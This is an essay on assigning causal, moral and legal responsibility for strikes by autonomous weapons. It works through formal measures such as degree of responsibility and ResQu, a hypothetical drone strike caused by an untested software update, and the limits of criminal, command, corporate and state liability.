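The degree of responsibility applies to a single event. It uses a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that depends on others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match and F be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start a fire, then

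F = max(L, M)

and if the wood is so wet that it takes both, then

F = min(L, M)

To find out what would have happened without the match, we set M to 0, leave the other equations alone and calculate F again.

By a simple test of causation, an act is a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test fails when something else would have produced the outcome anyway. If lightning and a match both occur and either is enough to start a forest fire, the forest burns whichever one we remove, so by this test neither is a cause.

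Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl fixed this by allowing changes elsewhere in the model. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some set of other changes. The outcome must still occur when we make those changes and leave the act in place, because otherwise the changes themselves might prevent it. The match counts as a cause of the fire because, without the lightning, the fire would have depended on it.

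Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a number. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a person's act, that person's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

and it is 0 if the act is not a cause. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, since any of them could have changed the result. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

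### Strikes with several approvers

Suppose three officers review a proposed strike and it goes ahead. Their scores depend on the rule for approval.

| Rule and what happened | Other changes needed | Each officer's degree |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve, and all do | 0 | 1 |
| Any one can stop the strike by objecting, and nobody does | 0 | 1 |
| Two approvals are enough, and all three approve | 1 | 1/2 |
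| One approval is enough, and all three approve | 2 | 1/3 |

The top two rows have the same score because a refusal would have prevented the strike in one case and an objection would have prevented it in the other. Requiring a fourth approval would not lower anyone's score. The scores therefore do not divide a fixed total and can add up to more than 1.

This partly answers the problem of many hands. An officer whose approval was essential cannot reduce their causal responsibility by pointing out that two colleagues also approved. But if approvals are redundant, an armed force could lower everyone's score by adding officers whose approval it does not need. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American injury law often rejects this kind of dilution and holds one wrongdoer no less responsible when another also caused the harm.

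The two measures can also give the same person opposite scores. Suppose an operator approves every recommendation the machine makes, and one of them leads to a strike on a bus. The operator's ResQu score is 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the approval. The operator's degree of responsibility for the strike is 1, because a refusal would have prevented it, however unlikely a refusal was. Both calculations are correct, so a prosecutor and the operator's lawyer could each cite the score that supports their case.

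ResQu counts habitual obedience as a lack of contribution, whereas the degree of responsibility ignores how likely the person was to refuse. Automation bias could produce this pair of scores, but so could a sensible decision to trust a machine that is nearly always right. Douer and Meyer object that the formula 1/(k + 1) applies to a known set of past actions, while designers need an average over events that have not happened yet. That is a good reason for designers to use ResQu, but not for investigators, who usually want to know about one strike.

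### Coin tosses and missing variables

An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets a ResQu score of 1, the highest possible, because knowing the machine's recommendation removes no uncertainty about the operator's choice. The weapon example avoids this result by assuming a rational operator, but the general formula does not include that assumption. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because the choice is fully predictable from the recommendation.

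A careful operator can also score 0. If the machine makes no mistakes, an operator who examines every image thoroughly will always agree with it, and so will get the same score as one who approves everything without looking. Only an exercise with planted errors would distinguish the two operators.

The score also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the operator who follows the machine 90 per cent of the time, and scores 0.47, overrules it exactly when the screen shows its confidence as "low". If the modeller includes the confidence display in Y, every decision becomes predictable and the score falls to 0. Douer and Meyer's formula requires all the machine's variables, but a modeller working from incomplete logs could easily miss one.

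ResQu also divides causal responsibility only between the operator and the machine. The contributions of the commander who lowered the drone unit's confidence level and the engineers who wrote its software would be counted as the machine's. A low score for the operator therefore doesn't mean that the remaining causal responsibility is the machine's.

The degree of responsibility has a similar weakness. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. In a model that includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, each child has a degree of 1/2. If the modeller adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. Suzy's rises to 1, or stays at 1/2 if the modeller excludes the unrealistic case in which Billy throws and misses. For two officers who both send a launch command, the degrees could depend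 on whether the log recorded whose command reached the missile first.

Halpern accepts that there may be no single right model and sees this as an advantage, because it makes people argue about which model best describes the world. That works if everyone can inspect the model. A supplier that builds the model alone could leave out its own decisions, much as it could draw a system's boundary to exclude itself.

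Feedback is also difficult to represent, because Halpern limits the account to models without loops, in which no variable affects itself through others. A modeller could represent the drone unit's loop of rising strikes and falling confidence levels by using separate variables for each hour, but STAMP, which treats feedback as central, would be a more natural way to find the problem in the first place.

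### What the scores leave out

The degree of responsibility has no variable for intention or duty, so lightning can have a degree of 1 for a forest fire. An officer who approves a strike on a school gets the same score whether they wanted to kill children, neglected to check the building's use or relied on a forged report. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. ResQu in its general form also leaves out intention and duty. The rational operator in the weapon example knows how good the machine is, but this knowledge affects how the operator decides, not whether anyone could fairly blame them.

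Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate quantity, the degree of blame. This is the person's degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting and weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

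Suppose a strike needs an officer's approval, and the officer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the target is a school. If the strike kills children there, the officer's degree of blame for their deaths is 0.01. If a proper check would have raised the estimate to 90 per cent, the degree of blame based on what the officer should have believed is 0.9. Chockler and Halpern allow either calculation. The choice between them depends on whether the officer had a duty to check, which the equations do not include.

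### Uses in design

ResQu is most useful for comparing designs before anyone builds them. If an operator's predicted score is close to zero, the designers can give them an independent source of information, or stop presenting the operator's approval as a safeguard and assign the duty to someone who can carry it out. Douer and Meyer also suggest showing operators and their managers both the score and the machine's error rate, so that neither misjudges the operator's contribution. Designers should check whether the person and machine together make fewer mistakes than the machine would alone, rather than simply try to raise the score, since students with poor judgement raised theirs by making worse decisions.

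The degree of responsibility can help designers find single points of failure. Chockler and Halpern note that a component with a degree of 1 is critical, whereas a degree of 1/3 means the outcome would survive the failure of any two such components. Suppose three officers each check a target list, any one of them can remove a target, and all three remove a school. Each has a degree of 1/3 for saving the school, and it seems that two of them could have made a mistake without harm.

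If all three officers relied on the same database, the designers should add the database's entry for the school to the model. If that entry had been out of date, as the records apparently were at Minab, all three would have approved the strike. The entry has a degree of 1, so the three checks protect the school against a careless officer but not against an outdated record.

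## How does a map of causes become a map of responsibility?

Measures of causal responsibility cannot show whether someone deserves blame. To judge that, investigators also have to consider what each person knew, what they could have done and what duties they had to others.

An army sends autonomous drones to attack military lorries on a supply road at night. Nobody can recall a drone after launch. The supplier has written an update to help the software recognise lorries parked under trees. The supplier's contract requires five days of tests after any change to target recognition, and an engineer reminds its release manager of this rule. The manager, who will lose a bonus if delivery is late, labels the update "minor" and sends it out untested. An army acceptance officer, who is supposed to obtain a test report for every update, sees the label and approves this one without a report. A planner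 chooses the road and the hour, a commander authorises the mission, and an operator launches the drone. It mistakes a van with pipes on its roof for a rocket launcher and destroys it, killing the driver and a passenger.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a test from legal philosophy, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By this test, the update, its approval, the planner's choice of hour and the launch were all causes of these deaths. A full map of causes also includes one of the victims, the driver, whose decision to take that road was necessary for the drone to hit the van.

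The skipped test is a cause only if running it would have prevented the strike. Suppose testers run it afterwards on images of 200 loaded vans, and the new software mistakes 14 of them for rocket launchers. The contract allows two such errors, so the supplier would have had to withhold the update. The old software mistakes only one of the vans. If the new version repeats that mistake, the update caused the other 13 errors. For a typical misidentified van, the chance that the update caused the error is then 13/14, or about 93 per cent.

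### From cause to blame

Porter and colleagues, who include computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, distinguish two forms of moral responsibility. An event is attributable to people if they brought it about voluntarily, so that others can reasonably ask for their reasons. People are accountable for an event if they also deserve a response such as blame. As in Devitt's account, a blameworthy person must have contributed to the event, understood the situation and had a real choice. The release manager could have delivered late and lost the bonus, but someone forced at gunpoint to send the update would have had no real choice. The person must also have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people generally owe one another. Finally, they must be able to understand a demand for reasons and give their own.

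The acceptance officer did not know that the update was untested, but on Devitt's account this is not an excuse, because the officer could have found out by asking for the report. The van's driver had no duty to stay off the road and could not have foreseen the strike, so the driver is a cause of the deaths but not to blame for them. The drone's software contributed to the deaths but meets none of the other conditions. Porter and colleagues argue that such systems are not moral agents, because the systems cannot choose to act differently.

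### Mapping duties before anything goes wrong

A responsibility model records who is supposed to do what, and the resources they need to do it. In *Information Requirements for Enterprise Systems*, Sommerville, Lock and Storer (2012) use such models to design computer systems that several organisations share. They define a responsibility as an agent's duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state, within the norms of the organisation and society. Their diagrams show agents, duties and resources, with arrows for the flow of information. Resources can be physical, such as ambulances, which can run out, or informational, such as a digital map that everyone can consult at once.

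One of their diagrams covers a nuclear emergency at a coastal power station. The maritime rescue centre for the Clyde estuary has a duty to check the safety of shipping and relies on information from the police and a nuclear liaison officer. Engineers ask the people who hold each duty what information they need, where it comes from, how it reaches them and what they record. They also ask what would happen if the information were missing, wrong, incomplete, early or late.

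In the drone case, these questions could have exposed two faults before anyone died. The acceptance officer needs a test report but can approve an update without one. The planner needs the error rate of the software now on the drones, but nobody sends it, so the planner relies on a manual written for the old version. Interviews can also reveal that people understand the same duty differently. In an example from Sommerville and colleagues, the duty to "arrange" a university seminar may or may not include booking the room. The supplier and the army could likewise each assume that the other checks updates labelled "minor".

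The diagrams deliberately leave out how an organisation carries out its duties. That suits emergency coordinators, but a box marked "acceptance office" could represent one officer with forty updates to approve in a day, and the diagram would not show it. Sommerville and colleagues also count software among the agents that can hold duties, although they say that whoever holds a duty is accountable to some authority. A program that dispatches ambulances cannot be accountable to an authority, so a person needs a matching duty to supervise it.

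Porter and colleagues avoid this problem by giving machines tasks but no duties. They also propose that a person's duties should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available and compatible with each other. The release manager's duties were incompatible because the supplier expected the manager both to deliver on time and to hold back untested software. Whoever designed the job is therefore partly at fault.

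### Tracing one event back to people

After an accident, investigators need to connect duties to a particular event. Porter and colleagues analyse each part of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution. The responsibility can be causal, moral, legal or role-based. The occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. They mark the decisions, actions and omissions of machines with an asterisk to distinguish them from those of people.

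Separating occurrences prevents the common mistake of treating responsibility for one as responsibility for another. The acceptance officer is plainly responsible for approving the update without a report, but may or may not be responsible for the deaths. If the skipped test would have found no fault, the officer still neglected a duty but did not cause the deaths.

Porter and colleagues try out their method on an imaginary collision between a crewless cargo ship and a crewed ship. An operator on shore sees the danger, but the connection fails before they can steer away. The cargo ship switches to autonomous operation. Salt covers its poorly maintained cameras, its software cannot classify the other ship in time, and the collision kills several sailors.

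They first draw the causes, then add duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. The missing command is not attributable to the operator, who had no connection. But the operator may have been able to raise an alarm, so they add the possible failure to do so to the diagram and ask whether it was a breach of duty. The owner could probably have foreseen that dirty cameras made a collision more likely, and investigators would ask whether the owner could have had them cleaned. An investigator who considered only the lost connection would have missed both questions.

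The method does not determine how much blame each person deserves. Porter and colleagues accept that control and knowledge are often matters of degree, but their diagrams include no rule for weighing them.

### Checks before, during and after use

People can be held accountable for a strike only if someone can demand an explanation from them. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a military review board, that can ask questions, pass judgement and sometimes impose consequences. A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. The commander who authorised the drone's mission owes one even if it shows that the decision was reasonable.

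Verdiesen's framework has a technical layer for the weapon, a sociotechnical layer for the people who operate it and a governance layer for the institutions that supervise them. Each layer needs control or oversight before, during and after the weapon's use. Verdiesen placed the existing instruments of the Dutch armed forces on this grid of layers and stages.

| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
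| Governance | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Post-mission review |
| Sociotechnical | Rules of engagement | Forward air control, in which a controller directs aircraft | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control status, which sets how freely a unit may fire | Guidance of the missile | Assessment of the damage |

Autonomous weapons leave two gaps in the middle column. Operators may be unable to direct a weapon's particular actions, and no independent body monitors those actions as they happen. Verdiesen therefore thinks that institutional oversight is needed in addition to meaningful human control. Verdiesen places Umbrello's account in the sociotechnical layer and objects that it disregards governance.

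None of the nine Dutch instruments in the table would have caught the untested update, because they govern missions, not software changes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) adapts the same periods to AI systems in general, so that "before" includes design decisions. An investigator could then place the supplier's test and the army's acceptance check in the first column and ask who supervised them. Verdiesen's framework still needs a formal test, as the thesis acknowledges.

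### The van, person by person

The three methods supply different parts of a map of the drone case. A responsibility model shows the duties and missing information, the York framework connects people to particular events, and Verdiesen's grid shows where nobody was checking. The table below combines the results.

| Actor | Causal contribution | Knowledge | Duty | Resulting responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
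| Release manager | Sent out the untested update | Knew that the contract required a test | Hold back untested software | Serious blame |
| Supplier's directors | Tied the manager's bonus to delivery dates | Could have foreseen that a manager might skip a test | Avoid giving managers conflicting duties | Some blame for the pressure |
| Engineer | Wrote the faulty code | Knew it needed a test, but not that the manager had skipped it | Write code carefully and report what it needs | Causal only, if the work was careful |
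| Acceptance officer | Approved the update | Did not know, but could have asked | Obtain a report for every update | Blame for neglect, or less if overloaded |
| Planner | Chose the road and hour | Had error rates for the old version only | Use current information | Owes an explanation; little or no blame |
| Commander | Authorised the mission | Believed the software had passed its tests | Use only weapons fit for the mission | Owes an explanation; no blame on these facts |
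| Operator | Launched the drone | Believed the same as the commander | Complete the launch checks | Causal only |
| Drone's software | Classified the van as a launcher | Cannot understand what it does | None, only a task | Causal only |

The operator and the commander could both have refused to go ahead, so neither lacked control in the simplest sense. They are not to blame, because they had no reason to refuse. The release manager did have a reason to refuse, and losing a bonus is not the sort of pressure that excuses people.

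In a second version of the case, the engineer learns an hour before the launch that the manager skipped the test and telephones to warn the commander, who authorises the mission anyway. The strike still happens, and the causes in the table are unchanged. The commander's degree of responsibility is 1 in both versions, because the strike needed the commander's approval. But in the second version the commander knowingly risked other people's lives, which is reckless unless something very important justified it. The decision might be defensible if the lorries were about to supply rockets for an attack on a city, but no diagram can settle whether it was.

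The manager's blame does not fall when the commander's rises, because the manager did the same thing for the same reason and did not know that anyone would warn the commander. The operator's blame also stays the same, unless the commander passed on the warning.

### Does shared responsibility disappear?

The victims' families could read every row of the table and still not feel that anyone had answered for the deaths. The manager can point to the officer's check, the officer to the manager's label and the commander to both. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) describes responsibility diffusing across designers, operators and policymakers in this way. An army or a supplier could even benefit from a longer table, because each person's part would look smaller and the organisation could carry on as before.

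In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026), Elke Schwarz makes the more basic criticism that a decade or more of scholarship on military AI has not closed the responsibility gap in a way that takes wider notions of ethics seriously. Scholars have focused instead on questions such as how to achieve responsibility by design, or how to write requirements for an AI system's life cycle into policy. Schwarz calls this work important, but objects that it concentrates on legal compliance and that the elastic phrase "responsible AI" may hollow out ethical thinking.

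Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to Latin terms for pledging again, or in return. To be responsible is to answer to other people, which means regarding everyone affected by a use of force as a human being and not as a "datapoint". Schwarz's criticism would apply to the drone case even if every entry in the table were correct. Officials might complete the table and believe they had met their responsibility, even though nobody had spoken to the families.

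Others share this worry. Schwarz (2025) had already written in *On the new demise of ethics* that ethics "has taken a leave of absence" in militaries that depend on AI. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, includes the heading "Traceability is not Accountability". An army can have a complete record of who approved the update and still have no one who will answer for it.

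Devitt is concerned that the burden may fall on the operator instead of disappearing. Crawford describes "bad apples", whom armed forces blame for killing civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions in war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom an organisation has put in an impossible position. They may take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, as in a moral crumple zone, and may also blame themselves whatever an inquiry finds.

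This self-blame can amount to moral injury, the psychological harm of feeling ethically compromised by one's work. Devitt describes "extreme moral witnesses", operators who come to feel a target's humanity so intensely that killing the person violates their own beliefs. A safeguard can make this more likely, because checking a target carefully may mean watching someone closely. But Devitt warns against exaggerating the risk. In a 2019 US Air Force study, about 6 per cent of pilots who flew aircraft remotely had post-traumatic stress disorder.

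The 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people, supports much of this criticism. Devitt reports that twelve of the sixteen personnel involved received punishments, ranging from removal from command to reprimands and retraining. But the charity never received an answer when it asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. Devitt sees this as a case in which nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the system that led to the attack, although those punished did include a general.

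### Answering together

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) describes a kind of responsibility that people can share without dividing it. People act jointly when each intentionally does their part to achieve a shared end. Each has that end only because the others do, and each knows this. Each person is then responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome.

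In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man digging, possibly to plant a bomb. Analysts conclude from a drone's close-up images that he is planting one, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. The soldier and the analysts contribute knowledge and the operator contributes force, but they and the commander are all jointly responsible for killing the man. Under the armed force's own rules, the commander alone might be responsible, and Miller thinks we should then ask whether those rules are adequate.

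This is a good reply to the claim that responsibility must shrink as more people share it, but it is harder to apply to the van. The planner, commander and operator shared the end of destroying enemy lorries, but none of them intended to kill civilians. The release manager may have had no end beyond delivering on time. For unintended harm, Miller argues that leaders who deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for unjust harm if they knew or should have known of the risk, and that designers, manufacturers and operators with the same information share that responsibility. The commander who received no warning about the update is therefore still much less open to blame than the one who did.

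Miller also distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy. A whole crew could be jointly responsible for a death, and so have to answer for what they did together, even if none of them did anything wrong.

Miller's more practical proposal is to redesign institutional roles. When an institution gives someone a new duty, it can also create a moral responsibility that nobody had before. After the van's destruction, the army could appoint a release officer who must read each test report, and the drones would accept new software only with that officer's key. If an untested update got through again, the officer would have to explain why. The duty would have to be achievable, though, as the York criteria require.

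Devitt's interview questions could help an army check this beforehand. After an exercise, researchers would ask people when they felt responsible, free to use their own judgement and capable of deciding. If a release officer reported feeling responsible but unable to refuse an update, the army may have assigned the duty without the power to carry it out. Because these feelings may be mistaken, researchers would need to compare the answers with what the officer could actually do.

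### Why a drone cannot be a partner

Miller denies that machines can take part in joint action. If robots replaced the analyst and the operator, the robot operator would fire only if the robot analyst identified a bomber, but the analyst would make the identification whether or not the operator was going to fire. The dependence runs one way, and a programmer set each robot's end. Two people in the same positions would share the end of killing the man only if they knew he was planting a bomb, and each would act because the other shared that end.

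Programmers could try to make the dependence mutual, so that each of two robots fires only if the other does. Miller suggests that neither could then go first unless one controlled the other, and then they would not be acting jointly. People can escape such a deadlock by talking and agreeing as equals.

The deadlock argument is not very strong, since engineers can program machines to signal readiness and then act at an agreed moment. Miller's better argument is that machines cannot recognise moral reasons as moral reasons. They can follow physical substitutes, such as a rule to shoot only at figures that carry weapons and are not close to anyone else. A robot that follows this rule more accurately after training has not learned why it should spare civilians. Two robots might therefore coordinate perfectly and still be unable to answer to anyone for a death.

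If Miller is right, investigators should not treat the drone as a member of the group that destroyed the van. The drone bears no moral responsibility, so nobody can reduce their own share by assigning some to it. Miller also thinks armed forces should not use weapons that no one can override after launch. On that view, whoever chose drones that nobody could recall bears some responsibility, whether or not the supplier tested the update.

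### Accepting responsibility in advance

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that people can close the gap by accepting moral responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions before they use it. They call this a "moral gambit" because the person cannot fully predict those actions. They think the gambit can be justified for some non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones, so it would not justify sending out the drone that destroyed the van. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* makes a related suggestion about decisions to go to war. Proxy responsibility means taking responsibility for decisions that another actor or a machine has made.

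Miller also wants people to take on duties beforehand, but bases their responsibility on their role and on what they knew or should have known about the risk. Taddeo and Blanchard give more weight to a person's willingness to accept responsibility.

Someone who accepts responsibility gives the victims' families a person to turn to, but does not become guilty of someone else's mistake. If a general had agreed to answer for everything the drones did, the general would owe the families an explanation and an apology after the strike, but the release manager would still be the one who skipped the test. Acceptance also has to be voluntary, which is hard to guarantee in an organisation where people must follow orders. A junior officer whose superiors tell them to accept responsibility for a weapon is close to being a cooked apple before anything has gone wrong.

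### The objections that survive

People can share responsibility without it disappearing, because one person's blame does not reduce another's. The telephone call made the commander blameworthy without making the manager any less blameworthy.

Suppose the supplier had run the test and the software had mistaken only two of the 200 vans, as the contract allows. If the drones encounter 500 loaded vans in a year, the army should then expect them to attack about five. One could still object that nobody can predict which five, but the people who accepted that error rate cannot call the deaths unforeseeable, and they have to justify the limit they chose.

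But the software might also fail in a way that nobody had imagined and no reasonable test would have covered. Porter and colleagues hold that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless we allow it to "evaporate". Their diagrams assume this but do not prove it. Porter and colleagues also treat an institution's moral agency as ultimately that of its members, so an investigator who found every member blameless could not blame the institution instead. A real gap in responsibility would remain, and on Sparrow's view its importance depends on how often such accidents happen.

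Devitt's concern about operators also still applies. Even if an inquiry completely clears the drone's operator, the operator may still feel guilty, and the public may still blame the person who launched it. An army can reduce this danger by explaining the findings publicly and not asking operators to approve things they cannot check.

Schwarz's criticism still applies wherever an armed force answers only to itself. Verdiesen's framework requires a forum, but if that forum is a group of officers reading a classified report, the families have no one to question. Chateigner concludes from eight cases from 1988 to 2025 that no single safeguard is enough, and proposes named accountability roles, deployment thresholds, a NATO evaluation standard and audits that use undisclosed tests. A named officer could at least meet the families, explain what happened and, with enough authority, ground the drones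 until the supplier had fixed the software.

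## Whom can the law hold to account?

Families who have met the officer in charge of the drones may also want a court to decide who broke the law. The international lawyer Marta Bo reports in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon system (AWS) or any other AI targeting system. Legal writing about such trials is therefore partly prediction.

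Criminal courts judge each defendant separately because they can take away a convicted person's liberty. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant did the forbidden act with a guilty state of mind, and judges must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. Someone who maps a sociotechnical system to explain an accident, rather than to prove guilt, may find twenty people who contributed to two deaths but none whom a court could convict.

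### Crimes by individuals

In the second version of the van case, the commander authorised the mission after hearing that nobody had tested the update. If prosecutors charged the commander with the war crime of attacking civilians, they would have to prove an act, a mental element and a causal link.

The commander's act is less obvious than it would be with a rifle, because the commander authorised an attack on lorries and the drone selected the van. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who doubts whether a prohibited attack that results from a software failure counts as the commander's act. This doubt can be overstated, since a commander whose artillery shell lands on a farmhouse still fired the shell, even without choosing the farmhouse. The doubt is more serious when a weapon selects among many objects over several hours.

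The mental element is the largest obstacle. According to Bo, the International Criminal Court requires direct intent for war crimes of this kind. The commander who received the warning wanted to hit lorries and hoped the software would work, which is recklessness rather than direct intent. In *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, the lawyer Joshua Hughes (2020) points out that other international courts have accepted recklessness, but the court's statute requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise. Bo expects judges to give more weight to known risks and failures to supervise as people increasingly oversee machines instead of attacking targets themselves. A court that took this approach might convict the commander who heard the warning, but not the one who had no reason to doubt the software.

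Judges would still need to decide which risks are unjustifiable. States have not agreed on an error rate above which a weapon is unlawfully indiscriminate. The van contract allowed the software to mistake two out of 200 loaded vans for launchers, and a prosecutor who called this reckless could not cite an accepted figure to prove it.

To prove causation, prosecutors must connect the accused to the deaths, although years and other people's decisions may separate the two. Courts often ask whether the result was foreseeable and whether a later act broke the connection. The release manager's lawyer could argue that the acceptance officer's approval broke it. Bo warns that nobody may be able to apply the test when the system is opaque.

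The standard of proof matters too. Tests after the strike suggested a 93 per cent chance that the update had caused the error. A civil court could accept that, because it usually asks only whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. In a criminal trial, the remaining 7 per cent might amount to a reasonable doubt. If the army had kept the drone's images of the van, investigators could run the old software on them and largely settle whether the update caused the error.

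Bo is replying to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that this difficulty is nothing new. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime, so for Heller the accountability gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. He expects them to make it smaller, because they should misidentify fewer targets. Bo objects that human and machine errors are hard to separate because armed forces use people and machines together, and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She also thinks officials use the word "mistake" to hide faults in the whole targeting process. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how the person who estimates casualties can blame pressure from the commander, while the commander can blame the estimate.

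Heller is right that criminal law excuses honest mistakes for good reasons. But even if machines made fewer mistakes, that would not show whether a particular mistake was honest. If a planner had set an indefensible limit, a low overall error rate would not excuse the planner.

Courts also risk convicting an operator in a moral crumple zone. Bo cites the term "forced error" for a mistake that earlier events in the system made inevitable. An operator with ninety seconds to check each vehicle could use this idea as a defence, and the records of who set that pace would be the main evidence.

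### Commanders and their subordinates

Command responsibility allows a court to convict a superior for a crime they did not order. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, prosecutors must show that a military commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, punish or report it. They must also show that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

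Many lawyers hope this doctrine will close the gap because "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one (Bo cites an article by Alessandra Spadaro titled "A Weapon is No Subordinate"), and if the drone's operator acted innocently, there is no crime for which the commander could answer.

Hughes thinks the doctrine still covers part of the problem. If an operator secretly raises the number of civilian deaths that a weapon is set to allow, and the commander ignores reports of it, the operator has committed a crime and the commander is responsible in the usual way. Hughes also thinks that commanders must make sure their machines can be used lawfully. They need the knowledge of a reasonable commander at their level, not a programmer's. Hughes borrows a similar standard for operators from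 the lawyer Marco Sassòli, and compares them to drivers, who must know what a car can do but don't need to understand its engine.

### Layers of control

Hughes mainly argues that existing international law can regulate autonomous weapons in most cases, if lawyers apply it to everyone who controls them. Hughes arranges these people in four layers, each of which narrows what the weapon may do.

| Layer | Who exercises control | What they decide | Main legal difficulty |
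|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Leaders of a state or armed group | Whether to fight, and under which rules | Claims usually run against the state |
| Procurement | Officials who review weapons | Whether to approve a weapon, and for what uses | A careless review is not an international crime |
| Technical | Programmers and engineers | What the software recognises as a target | They often work in peacetime, without criminal intent |
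| Tactical | Commanders and operators | The targets, area and time of an attack | They may not understand the software's limits |

Hughes treats the weapon as a legal agent of these people, as a child or an animal may be, so they answer for what it does. The lawyer Tetyana Krupiy has proposed a more collective approach, which Hughes reads as making the whole sociotechnical system responsible. Hughes accepts the description but rejects that conclusion, because holding a "system" responsible would shield the individuals who did wrong. This is a sensible way for lawyers to use systems thinking. It helps them identify whose conduct to examine, and the court then judges each person separately.

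The hardest cases are in the technical layer. If a programmer deliberately makes a weapon treat civilians as targets, Hughes would apply a German legal doctrine that covers people who commit crimes through someone else, such as an adult who uses an innocent child. The International Criminal Court's statute refers to committing a crime "through another person", so judges would have to interpret it broadly to cover a drone. They may not need to, because rigging a weapon is similar to planting a bomb, and someone who plants a bomb commits the crime directly.

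A war crime, unlike genocide or a crime against humanity, must have a link to an armed conflict, so a developer who writes malicious code in peacetime may escape a war crimes charge even if the weapon kills civilians years later. Hughes calls this the biggest gap and relies on national law to fill it.

Most developers who cause harm will have been careless rather than malicious. At the International Criminal Court, an accomplice must act for the purpose of assisting the crime. The van's release manager wanted a bonus and had no wish to help anyone attack civilians, so a charge of aiding a war crime would fail there. A national prosecutor could consider manslaughter or a similar offence instead.

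Suppliers who know what their product will be used for can be held criminally responsible. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the firm that supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. It convicted the owner and his deputy but acquitted a technician, after the court's legal adviser explained that knowledge could not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the supply. The court judged the technician by what he himself could have done, even though his firm had contributed to mass murder.

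Hughes also discusses Geoffrey Corn's proposal to hold weapons reviewers responsible for defects they knew or should have known about. This would be new law, though it resembles command responsibility. It could be used against a reviewer who ignored a bad test result, but Hughes warns against using it when a system is too complex for any reasonable reviewer to understand.

The claim that present law mostly suffices therefore holds only if judges accept that people act through machines, states accept that manufacturers can remain responsible after delivery, and national courts deal with the rest. Hughes gives a useful reply to anyone who thinks autonomy puts a weapon beyond the law by showing that lawyers can find a rule for most wrongdoers, but this does not mean that anyone will enforce the rules.

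### Suing the supplier

The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so claims against companies usually go to national civil courts. A claimant might argue that the product was defective or lacked proper warnings. Weapons often come from companies in several countries, which makes it harder to establish who caused the fault and where to sue.

American law gives military suppliers further protection. In a 1988 case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about and the government did not. The van's supplier would probably lose this defence, because it skipped a test the contract required and labelled the update "minor".

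But foreign victims may never get to make that argument in court. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build the *Vincennes*'s combat system. In 1992, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because American law bars claims arising from combat, so no trial examined whether the designers should have displayed how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing.

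### What a state can answer for

A claim against a state can succeed without a guilty individual, for example when nobody can establish which of three officers should have stopped a strike. The claimant must show that the conduct legally counts as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution, and that it breached one of the state's international obligations. What soldiers and officials do is attributed to the state even when they disobey orders.

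Autonomy complicates attribution because a state can act only through people. Suppose an air-defence gun in automatic mode hits an airliner, and the gun's operator had two seconds to intervene. Even if the operator arguably did nothing that caused the deaths, other officials chose the gun, approved its settings and ordered the crew to switch it on, and their decisions are human conduct that belongs to the state. Lawyers could instead call the gun an agent of the state, which would make attribution easy but give machines a legal standing that might later help people avoid blame.

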